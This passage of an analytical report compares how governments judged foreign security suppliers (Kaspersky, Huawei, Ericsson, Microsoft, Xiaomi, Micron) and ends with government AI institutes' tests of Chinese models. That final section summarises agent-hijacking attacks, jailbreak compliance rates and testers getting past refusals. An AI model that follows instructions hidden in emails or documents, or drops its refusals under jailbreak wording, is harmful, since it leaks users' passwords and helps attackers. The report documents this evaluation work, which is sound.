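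On 21 March, Kaspersky's German company asked the Administrative Court in Cologne for an urgent order to make the BSI stop and revoke the warning. The court refused on 1 April, and the Higher Administrative Court in Münster dismissed the appeal on 28 April, as BornCity's *OLG court ruling* records.

The Cologne judges reasoned that antivirus software basically has all the features of a security gap because of its extensive permissions. People nevertheless recommend it because they trust the manufacturer. If that trust is no longer assured, there is a security gap in the legal sense, which implies that a program can develop one without any change to its code.

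The Münster judges held that antivirus programs have security gaps simply because of the way they work. This would apply to Kaspersky's American and European competitors too, so the judges could distinguish Kaspersky only on the second part of the test, which was whether there was enough reason to think that using its program was dangerous. They found "sufficient indications" that it was, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*. They accepted the BSI's view that Russia's military and intelligence activity and its threats against Germany created a considerable risk of a successful attack, especially through Kaspersky's software.

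Both courts accepted a form of the jurisdiction argument under a law about product security. The statute's broad definition supports them, since the power to read and change every file is a property of the program. But their approach also let them uphold the warning without a technical examination of Kaspersky's code.

Both rulings came from urgent proceedings, in which judges make only a summary assessment. Kaspersky then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected the complaint as inadmissible on 2 June 2022 because the company had not yet pursued a full trial. In its decision (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Nichtannahmebeschluss*, 2022), the court said that the main case was still undecided and that the lower courts still needed to clarify the facts about the software's security.

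The constitutional judges also found that Kaspersky had not shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. Its figures for lost sales differed considerably from those it had given the lower courts for the same date. The company also said that the war had already reduced its sales before the warning.

The BSI's warning was not binding. Such a warning is not a formal administrative order because it only advises against buying the product, according to a teaching case about a fictional antivirus company published by Mohr Siebeck (2023). When a customer later sought damages, a Munich court ruled that the BSI's warning about possible espionage did not make the software defective, Haar reported in *Ruling*. Under German law, a program could therefore have a security gap without being defective.

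### What the BSI's internal papers showed

In August 2022 the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on almost 370 pages of internal papers obtained under Germany's freedom of information law. The papers showed that the BSI had begun discussing Russian antivirus software about a week after the invasion. BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software* reports that Kaspersky then emailed the agency for support because worried customers were asking whether they could still use the company's products, and that the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, told colleagues not to respond.

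Officials debated whether Kaspersky still controlled its own software and whether there was "imminent danger". They weighed these concerns against the steps Kaspersky had taken since 2017 to open itself to inspection. The Interior Ministry, which supervises the BSI, was heavily involved and apparently pushed for a warning.

On 14 March the BSI sent Kaspersky a draft of its warning and gave it three hours to respond. The email went to two shared mailboxes, and Kaspersky missed the deadline, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Research*. Kaspersky said that it had invited the BSI to carry out tests and audits, and that the agency had accepted none of these offers before the warning.

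The journalists showed the papers to Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law in Bremen. He concluded that the BSI had started from the result and then looked for arguments, although the law requires it to base its work on scientific and technical knowledge. He thought a general warning about Russian products would have been better than making an example of Kaspersky.

The papers are good evidence that the process was rushed and that political officials took part in it. They are weaker evidence that the warning was wrong, because more testing would not have shown what Russia might do during a war. But three hours was too little time for Kaspersky to give a meaningful reply, and the agency could have accepted an audit without delaying the warning.

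Outsiders also have only part of the file. BSI told another person who requested the papers that it had withheld classified passages, including some on intelligence matters (*Ihre Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)*, 2022). It withheld others because they contained trade secrets that the company concerned, which BSI did not name in the letter, refused to release. Kipker may therefore have lacked some of the technical or intelligence evidence.

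In its defence, the BSI says that its published reasons were sufficient and that the courts upheld its decision. In *Kaspersky*, a report from early 2026, heise online says that nobody has substantiated the suspicion that political motives replaced technical ones, and that other critics thought the agency had waited far too long.

Germany did not warn the public about every Russian supplier. Members of parliament asked the government why there had been no warning about Protelion, the German subsidiary of the Russian security company Infotecs. In its answer, published by the Bundestag, the government said that a deeper examination was not needed and that the BSI had no information that the federal administration planned to use the product. It is reasonable to set priorities by how widely a product is used, but this means that the lack of a warning did not indicate trust in the product.

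### What can an inspector verify?

Kaspersky responded to the first American restrictions by moving some of its operations and inviting inspection. Kaspersky (2022) told customers that it had moved the processing of threat data to Zurich for users in Europe, the United States, Canada and several Asia-Pacific countries. It opened its first transparency centre there in 2018 and later added others. Governments and business customers can visit these centres to read source code, examine updates and detection rules, and build a program from its source to compare it with the released version.

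The last of these addresses the problem of binary equivalence that HCSEC struggled with for years. But a visit can answer only some of the questions that worried European governments:

| Question | What a visit can show |
|---|---|
| Does the source code contain a backdoor? | An inspector may find one but cannot prove that there is none. |
| Does the released program match the source code? | Yes, for the version that the inspector rebuilds. |
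| What will next week's update contain? | Nothing, because it does not exist yet. |
| Who reads the files that customers upload? | Very little, because the answer depends on access to the live servers. |
| Would the company obey a secret Russian order? | Nothing. |

Audits cover some of what a visit misses. Jochen Michels, Kaspersky's European head of public affairs, described several of them in emails to the BSI that a German lobbying register later published (Michels, in *Kaspersky-Warnung*). One covered how Kaspersky developed and released its antivirus databases between August 2024 and July 2025. Michels wrote that the auditors found the process secure against manipulation. Another covered the transfer and storage of suspicious files in data centres in Frankfurt, Zurich, Toronto and the Swiss town of Schlieren. Such audits help rule out a rogue employee or careless handling of data, but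 not managers acting under a state order.

Michels also cited a more favourable verdict from the Spanish government, whose National Cryptologic Centre had listed Kaspersky products for protecting computers and detecting attacks in its catalogue at the "high" security level.

An outage in October 2026 raised doubts about how far Kaspersky had separated its services from Russia. WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026) reported that Kaspersky's customer portal, VPN and password manager failed around the time that Ukrainian drones hit data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex. Kaspersky blamed technical problems and said that its antivirus protection and updates still worked. Nobody has confirmed that the strikes caused the outage, and it is unclear whether Kaspersky's systems still depend on Russian data centres. If they do, that would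 not necessarily break the company's promise, because it moved only the processing of threat data for certain regions.

### A warning without an end date

The German warning was still in force in October 2026. A new provision of the BSI Act requires the agency to remove a warning after six months unless sufficient indications of danger remain. In January 2026, Kaspersky demanded that the BSI apply this rule, arguing that no incident anywhere had confirmed the agency's fears in almost four years.

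According to Michels, the BSI department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it, and the agency's lawyers had pointed to the risk of a lawsuit. He quoted minutes of a meeting on 8 December 2025 at which the BSI's leaders decided to keep the warning. One department head said the facts had not changed and withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason. The vice-president agreed that the grounds for the warning still existed.

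The remark about raising doubts concerns the agency's reputation, which is not part of the legal test. The other argument is relevant to the test, because the BSI based its warning on Russia's war, which continues. Kaspersky's clean record is some evidence in its favor, but the record would look the same if a state had kept such access in reserve. The minutes come from a company that is campaigning against the warning and chose which passages to quote.

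The six-month rule suits flaws that a manufacturer can repair. Kaspersky cannot end the war, so a warning based on the war could last indefinitely, however many audits the company passes. Kaspersky has lobbied to limit BSI warnings to vulnerabilities that a manufacturer can patch, according to Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2026). This change would reverse the courts' 2022 interpretation.

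Kaspersky could still seek the full trial that the Constitutional Court told it to pursue. When heise online asked in early 2026, the Cologne court knew of no such case, and Kaspersky said only that it reserved the right to take legal action.

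## Were home and allied suppliers held to the same standard?

Home and allied suppliers faced much less public testing than Huawei, although some received equally harsh criticism after something went wrong. Britain published no annual report on Ericsson's or Nokia's engineering, so the public could not tell how unusual Huawei's faults were. The United States published a severe report on Microsoft, but the report led to recommendations rather than a ban.

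### No yearly report on Ericsson or Nokia

Ericsson and Nokia, the suppliers that gained from Britain's limits on Huawei, had no laboratory like HCSEC and no yearly public report. Such a report would almost certainly have listed flaws in their software too, because all software of that size has them.

Huawei's breaches of its own coding rules would be faults even if its rivals' code were no better. But quality is a reason to replace its equipment only if the replacement is better. The NCSC may have had private evidence that it was, though the public had nothing to compare with HCSEC's findings.

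### The day O2's network failed

One serious fault in Ericsson's software did become public, because it disrupted a whole British mobile network. O2 lost its data services at 4:30 in the morning on 6 December 2018. Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019) records that the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as people who used smaller companies that rented its network. Some customers could not make calls or receive messages.

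The cause was an expired security certificate, a digital document that software uses to prove its identity and that is valid only until a set date. Ericsson's programmers had written the certificate into a program that kept track of users' connections as they moved around, and the program stopped working when the certificate expired. It ran in the network core, the part of the network that the NCSC kept Huawei out of.

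Tech Monitor (2018) estimated that the fault behind O2's outage hit companies in 11 countries. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) lists SoftBank's customers in Japan, London's transport timetables and some NHS trusts among those affected. O2 planned to seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson, according to ITPro's *O2 outage*.

Ofcom investigated O2, because the law made the operator responsible for keeping its network available, and found no breach. O2's contract set conditions for testing Ericsson's software, and Ofcom considered O2's testing process robust. But the tests were not designed to catch a mistake of this kind, and nobody had told O2 about the certificate. Engineers needed about 12 hours to find a fix. Ofcom decided that O2 could not feasibly have done more beforehand.

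That conclusion is reasonable for a customer that has to rely on what its supplier discloses. HCSEC's analysts were better placed with Huawei because they had the source code and could have searched it for embedded certificates, though they might still have missed this one. A tester could also have exposed the fault by setting the system's clock past the expiry date, but would first have needed a reason to try.

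The outage shows that an allied supplier could make a basic error in critical software and that Britain's checks would not find it. It doesn't show that Ericsson's engineering was as bad as Huawei's. It was one mistake, and it stopped a network without letting an intruder in, whereas many of the flaws HCSEC reported could have helped an attacker. No public body followed up with a report on how Ericsson writes its software. BT has since chosen Ericsson for its own core network, so more of the country now depends on that software.

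### Different risks, common rules

The NCSC's reasons for calling Huawei a high-risk vendor also serve as its reply to the charge of double standards, since they imply that suppliers differ in risk even when their products have similar faults. China had carried out cyberattacks on Britain and could order Huawei to help with more. Sweden and Finland, the home countries of Ericsson and Nokia, had no comparable record. A government with few qualified analysts could sensibly have them examine Huawei's code first.

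This is a good reason to test Huawei more but a weaker reason to publish nothing about the other suppliers, because a hostile state can exploit an accidental flaw in Swedish equipment as easily as one in Chinese equipment.

British rules have since moved towards treating suppliers alike. After the O2 failure, Ofcom began asking all operators how they manage certificates. It also said it would expect them to get specific assurances from their suppliers and to show that critical software had been tested for this risk. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 then created wider duties, and in December 2022 a government code of practice set out detailed measures for meeting them. The NCSC's Vendor Security Assessment, which accompanies the code, advises operators on what evidence to gather about any equipment supplier, including how it develops, builds and tests its products and handles vulnerabilities.

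An operator that follows this advice will ask Ericsson many of the questions that HCSEC asked Huawei. But the operator usually lacks the laboratory access to source code that HCSEC had, and it does not have to publish the answers. The written standards are now much closer to equal, though the public still knows far more about Huawei's old products than about the equipment replacing them.

One German rule applies to components regardless of the supplier's nationality. According to a paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag, certain critical components need a certificate based on a BSI guideline. Operators could install a component without one if certification was not yet possible when they first used it, but this exception was due to end on 1 January 2026. Such certificates allow a fairer comparison of products, but they cannot establish whether a foreign state might pressure the manufacturer.

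### What American agencies did with exported equipment

The Snowden documents showed that the United States had done some of the things it feared from China. In December 2013 *Der Spiegel* described a catalogue of NSA tools for secretly accessing equipment from several makers, including the American companies Cisco and Juniper as well as Huawei. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal NSA document in his book *No Place to Hide*. It described how staff intercepted shipments of network equipment bound for foreign customers, installed hidden devices, repacked the boxes and sent them on.

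*The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in March 2014 that the NSA had also broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, in an operation called Shotgiant. Its aims included finding out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military and learning enough about Huawei's products to spy on the foreign customers who used them. Neither newspaper reported that the NSA had found proof of military links.

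These disclosures make the jurisdiction argument's central assumption more believable, since they show that a capable state will use exported technology for spying when it can. They also make it hard to present the danger as peculiarly Chinese or Russian. A Chinese or Brazilian official could apply the same reasoning to American routers and would have better documentary evidence than the United States published against Kaspersky.

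Britain has a reason to worry less about American equipment, because the two countries' intelligence agencies work closely together. This is a judgement about alliances, so the conclusion differs from one government to another.

The disclosures also show a limit of the argument, which concerns a state's legal power over a supplier. The NSA needed no such power over Huawei, and intercepting a parcel does not require the manufacturer's consent. Choosing a supplier from a friendly country removes the risk that a hostile government will give the company orders, but that government could still break into the company or tamper with a delivery.

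### The American report on Microsoft

The best evidence against a simple double standard is an American government board's report on Microsoft. In May 2023 hackers linked to China began reading emails in the company's Exchange Online service. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June. The hackers took about 60,000 of the department's emails, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* (2024), and Fortune (2024) named Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo among the officials affected. They had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login credentials. Combined with a flaw in Microsoft's authentication system, the key could open almost any Exchange Online account in the world, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*.

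The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that the Biden administration had set up in 2021, began investigating the intrusion in August 2023. A senior Homeland Security official chaired it. Its findings, published in April 2024, were at least as blunt as anything the Oversight Board wrote about Huawei. The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). It blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company and, according to Fortune, criticised Microsoft for a lack of sincerity about what it knew of the breach.

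So an American body was willing to publicly embarrass an American supplier over a real theft of government emails. Nobody has published evidence of comparable harm through Kaspersky's products on federal computers or through Huawei's equipment in British networks.

Microsoft and Kaspersky faced very different consequences. The Cyber Safety Review Board urged Microsoft to publish its plans for reform, and CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* describes recommendations for industry and government. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* notes that the board had no regulatory or enforcement powers. Kaspersky lost its federal business, and later its American market, without a published finding that it had caused any breach.

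The gap exists mostly because the United States does not fear that a hostile government will give orders to Microsoft, and because it could not easily do without the company. The board described Microsoft's products as underpinning national security, the economy and public health. Dropping Kaspersky, by contrast, had cost federal agencies very little. Dependence on Microsoft was a reason to demand higher standards from it, as the board did, but it also made the strongest penalty impractical.

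The board also reviewed a single incident after the damage was done, whereas HCSEC examined products every year in the hope of preventing one. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Since the order covered every committee, it is not good evidence of retaliation for the Microsoft report, but it did remove the people who had been willing to write that report.

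### Lithuania and Germany disagree about Xiaomi

In September 2021 Lithuania's deputy defence minister, Margiris Abukevičius, told people to stop buying Chinese phones and dispose of any they owned "as fast as possible". He was presenting a study in which the country's cyber security agency examined one phone each from Huawei, Xiaomi and OnePlus. The study attracted most attention for finding that Xiaomi's phone could censor phrases such as "Free Tibet".

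The study is unusually open about its evidence. Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre's *Assessment of cybersecurity of mobile devices supporting 5G technology sold in Lithuania* (2021) names the software versions, lists the servers that the phones contacted and prints part of the code. This lets outsiders check the conclusions, and several of them look weaker after checking:

| Finding | Detail in the same study |
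|---|---|
| Xiaomi's apps download a list of 449 terms and can block content that contains them. | The printed code compares the terms with the titles and text of adverts. Xiaomi had switched the filter off in the EU. |
| Huawei's app store sends users to outside stores, where some apps are infected. | The phone displays a warning first and asks twice for permission before installing anything. |
| Xiaomi's browser sends data on 61 parameters to servers in Singapore. | The claim that Xiaomi collects more than other makers comes from a review of other sources, not from tests of their phones. |
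| Xiaomi's cloud service sends an encrypted text message and deletes the record of it. | The phone says that it must send a message to check the number and asks for consent. |

The finding in the first row was the most disputed. The website XDA Developers concluded that the agency had mistaken an advert filter for a censorship tool. Smith (2021), in *Xiaomi phones seem to have a built-in ‘censorship’ blacklist*, reported that XDA found 2,210 entries in the file, not 449. The entries included rival phone brands, the phrase "download bollywood song" and some of Xiaomi's own product names, which make little sense as targets of political censorship. Xiaomi denied restricting what its users search for, read or say.

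XDA's explanation fits the published code better than the agency's broader description of blocked "multimedia content". But the list included "89 Democracy Movement" and "Long live Taiwan's independence", and a phone that hides adverts mentioning them is still filtering political speech, if only a small part of it. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence also stressed that Xiaomi could switch the filter on remotely without the user's permission. That is a fair point about access, although any manufacturer that controls a phone's updates could add such a filter later.

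Germany's BSI spent several months on its own examination after the Lithuanian accusations. In January 2022 a spokesperson said the agency had found no anomalies "that would require further investigation or other measures", as Rinke and Knolle reported for Reuters. Table.Media's *Allegations against Xiaomi* (2022) reports that the BSI examined several devices and gave the result in reply to a press enquiry. In the brief statement quoted in the press, the BSI did not explain what it had tested or how.

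The two agencies may have agreed on the facts. Both could have seen an inactive filter on a European phone, with Lithuania judging it by what Xiaomi might do with it and Germany by what the phone was doing. The German result is more reassuring to a buyer, though the Lithuanian one is easier to check. XDA Developers' *Germany’s security watchdog finds no evidence of censorship on Xiaomi phones* reports that the Lithuanian agency promised to answer the site's request for more information within a week but did not reply in that time.

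Two months later the BSI warned against Kaspersky because of what Russia might do, which was much closer to Lithuania's reasoning. The war in Ukraine and the deeper access of antivirus software help to justify the difference. Still, an agency that judges some products by what they do and others by what their makers' governments could do can reach either verdict without learning anything new about the product.

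Lithuania's choice of phones was one-sided. The ministry said it picked the three makers because they had recently brought 5G phones to the Lithuanian market and because "the international community" had identified them as risky. It also cited their known vulnerabilities, 144 for Huawei, nine for Xiaomi and one for OnePlus, without giving figures for Apple or Samsung. Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre's *Reports and statistics* lists earlier studies of cameras from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua and of a taxi app from Russia's Yandex, but names no Western product. Testing one Samsung phone the same way would have shown which findings were specific to Chinese makers.

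The timing also invited suspicion. McCaskill noted in *Users urged to 'throw away' Chinese smartphones over spying fears* that China was in a diplomatic dispute with Lithuania over the name of Taiwan's new office there. Politics seems to have affected the advice more than it affected the laboratory work. The agency found no problem with the OnePlus phone and recommended only that users "take an interest in the software and hardware used", but the deputy minister told them to throw away Chinese phones in general.

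### China's verdict on Micron

China has used the same kind of power against an American supplier, with even less explanation. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a security review of the products that Micron, a maker of memory chips, sold in the country. On 21 May it said that Micron had failed and that operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from the company. This rule could cover telecoms, transport and finance, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*.

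China's regulator said that Micron's products had serious network security risks and endangered the supply chain for critical infrastructure. JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023) noted that the statement gave no details of the risks. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese engineers found a flaw or which chips they examined. Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023) reported that the US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", but outsiders could not check that statement either.

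The procedure was also unclear. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, found that the announcement did not fit the published rules well. Those rules normally require an infrastructure operator to request a review before buying a particular product for a particular use. The regulator instead reviewed a whole supplier, apparently on its own initiative. It had done something similar in 2021 with the ride-hailing company DiDi, and only afterwards added the relevant ground for review to its rules.

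Chinese commentators offered a motive for the review that had little to do with flaws in Micron's products. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, linked the review to repeated changes to American export controls on chips. Other Chinese articles accused Micron of lobbying for those controls, a claim DigiChina did not try to verify. Experts quoted in *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, insisted that the ban was an individual case and not aimed at any country.

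Retaliation is a plausible explanation, but there is also a security argument. China's review rules cover the risk that politics or trade disputes will interrupt supplies, and American export controls had made that risk real. The NCSC made nearly the same argument when it listed American sanctions among its reasons for distrusting Huawei's future products. In both cases, American export policy had made a supplier less dependable, regardless of the quality of its code.

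The Chinese regulator's published verdict on Micron was a few sentences long. The American directive against Kaspersky was nearly as uninformative when it appeared in 2017. The difference is that Kaspersky's challenge later put much of the US government's reasoning on the public record.

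## What have government AI institutes found in Chinese models?

Government AI institutes found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones, most clearly at programming and hacking, and usually had weaker safeguards against misuse. CAISI published six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, one jointly with UK AISI. Some findings soon went out of date. DeepSeek's best model was more expensive than an American rival in 2025, but its successor was usually cheaper in 2026. In August 2026, a new Chinese model overturned the institutes' findings on hacking ability from three weeks earlier.

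### What the tests measure

Nobody can read a model's weights like source code, so the institutes give the model tasks and score the results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI downloads a Chinese model's weights and runs them on its own cloud servers, and uses closed American models through cloud services. Before scoring GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced two of the developer's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

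| Kind of test | What the model has to do | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Science, knowledge and mathematics | Answer exam questions and competition problems | Many correct answers |
| Software engineering | Fix faults in real programs, or rewrite a program in another programming language | Many working programs |
| Abstract reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle | Many solved puzzles |
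| Cyber | Solve hacking puzzles, turn a known flaw into a working attack, or get through a simulated company network | Depends on who uses the model |
| Agent hijacking | Do office work without obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in emails or documents | Few successful attacks |
| Safeguards | Refuse requests for harmful help | Few harmful answers |

The tests in the GLM-5.2 report measured how capable the model is and how easily someone could misuse it. None of them looked for a backdoor, although NIST lists backdoors in foreign models among the center's subjects.

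### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025

CAISI first evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's announcement of 30 September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, lists 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

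The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within weeks of its release on 6 November 2025. CAISI published its scores alongside those of the earlier models, as percentages of tasks solved:

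| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
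| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

How far DeepSeek lags depends on the American model it is compared with. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight of these benchmarks, by 33 points on Cybench but by less than one on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Opus 4 in science and on both mathematics benchmarks. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on every benchmark except the two cyber ones. NIST's summary that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models" is therefore too broad, though it is accurate for the American frontier.

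CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It had the highest score of any model on SMT 2025, but GPT-5 and Opus 4 kept their lead in cyber and software tasks. Few people were using it. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same point. Both assessments also tested whether the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

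### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026

CAISI (2026) first measured the gap in months in its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. It combined the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model and judged V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months.

The two estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests. V4 was roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. It did much worse on three that DeepSeek had left out, which cover abstract reasoning, rewriting programs and solving hacking puzzles. On the abstract reasoning test it scored 46%, compared with 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

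Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. It rated the model close to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AISI, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability.

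The GLM-5.2 report includes these percentages. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that the company had released only to selected users.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 (estimate) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | No result | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
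| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing programs) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All the models solved nearly every problem on the mathematics test, so it no longer separated them. PortBench separated them best among the software tests, with both Chinese models scoring little more than half as high as the two American ones. CAISI built PortBench and has kept its tasks private, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on them.

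PortBench also gives a reason to doubt Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% that CAISI had recorded in May for the older Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek V4 was small, and CAISI was right to qualify its conclusion with "probably". The only sizeable difference between the two models in the table is on the hacking puzzles, where CAISI estimated V4's score from a sample of the tasks.

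### Which models were cheaper?

Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use, because it may need many more tokens to finish the same job. CAISI therefore compared the cost of comparable work.

In a September 2025 comparison across 13 benchmarks, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance.

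By May 2026 the result had mostly reversed. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it ruled out those that were much weaker or cost much more per token. For tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

The developers' prices help to explain this range:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
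|---|---|---|
| New text that the model reads | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text that it has already read and stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text that it writes | $3.48 | $4.50 |

A job with a million tokens of new text, ten million of stored text and a million of output costs $5.37 with V4 and $6.00 with GPT-5.4 mini. With two million tokens of new text, no stored text and the same output, V4 costs $6.96 and GPT-5.4 mini still costs $6.00. V4 is therefore cheaper for long jobs in which a model repeatedly uses the same material, provided that it does not use many more tokens than GPT-5.4 mini.

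UK AISI found much larger savings because it used Anthropic's expensive Opus models for comparison. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the Chinese models through other providers, so its actual costs may have been different.

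A buyer might save little or nothing on some work by choosing DeepSeek V4 over a small American model, but could save a lot by replacing Opus with it. In either case, buyers can no longer rely on the 2025 finding that DeepSeek costs more.

### Hijacking and harmful requests

An AI agent is a model that can act for its user, for example by reading and sending email. An agent is hijacked when it comes across someone else's instructions while working and follows them instead of its user's. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

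CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common "jailbreak", wording meant to stop a model from refusing. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This was the widest gap in the announcement, and it did not depend on how capable the models were.

The published assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 did not cover hijacking or safeguards. CAISI covered both topics again in its assessment of GLM-5.2, and the results were better than readers of the 2025 announcement would have expected.

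For the hijacking test, CAISI gave the model a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and kept the most effective one for each model and situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so CAISI had good reason to say only that the model "appears potentially more robust".

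The safeguard results varied with the kind of request:

- **Openly malicious cyber questions.** GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30, with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- **Building attacks step by step.** On ten tasks without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused, even over as many as 300 messages.
- **Sensitive biology questions.** It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

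GLM-5.2 seems to have responded more to how a request sounded than to what the work could be used for. It would probably refuse a plain request for help with a crime, but might accept the same work presented as an ordinary technical exercise.

Comparing GLM-5.2's results with R1-0528's 94% would not give a valid measure of improvement, because CAISI changed both the requests and the jailbreaks. The comparison within the July report is sounder, but CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 without any. Those are the versions people would use if they ran GLM-5.2 themselves, but the results do not show how well the American models would refuse without the filters.

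Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can retrain or alter it until it stops refusing, a further problem that no score measures. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The British testers met few obstacles. DeepSeek V4 occasionally refused a cyber task, but they got past the refusals with a few more attempts.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

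Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. It covered only hacking, and only some of the two institutes' tests, because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and the benchmark records how far it gets. The lowest levels include making the program crash. At the highest level, the attacker can run any code on the target.

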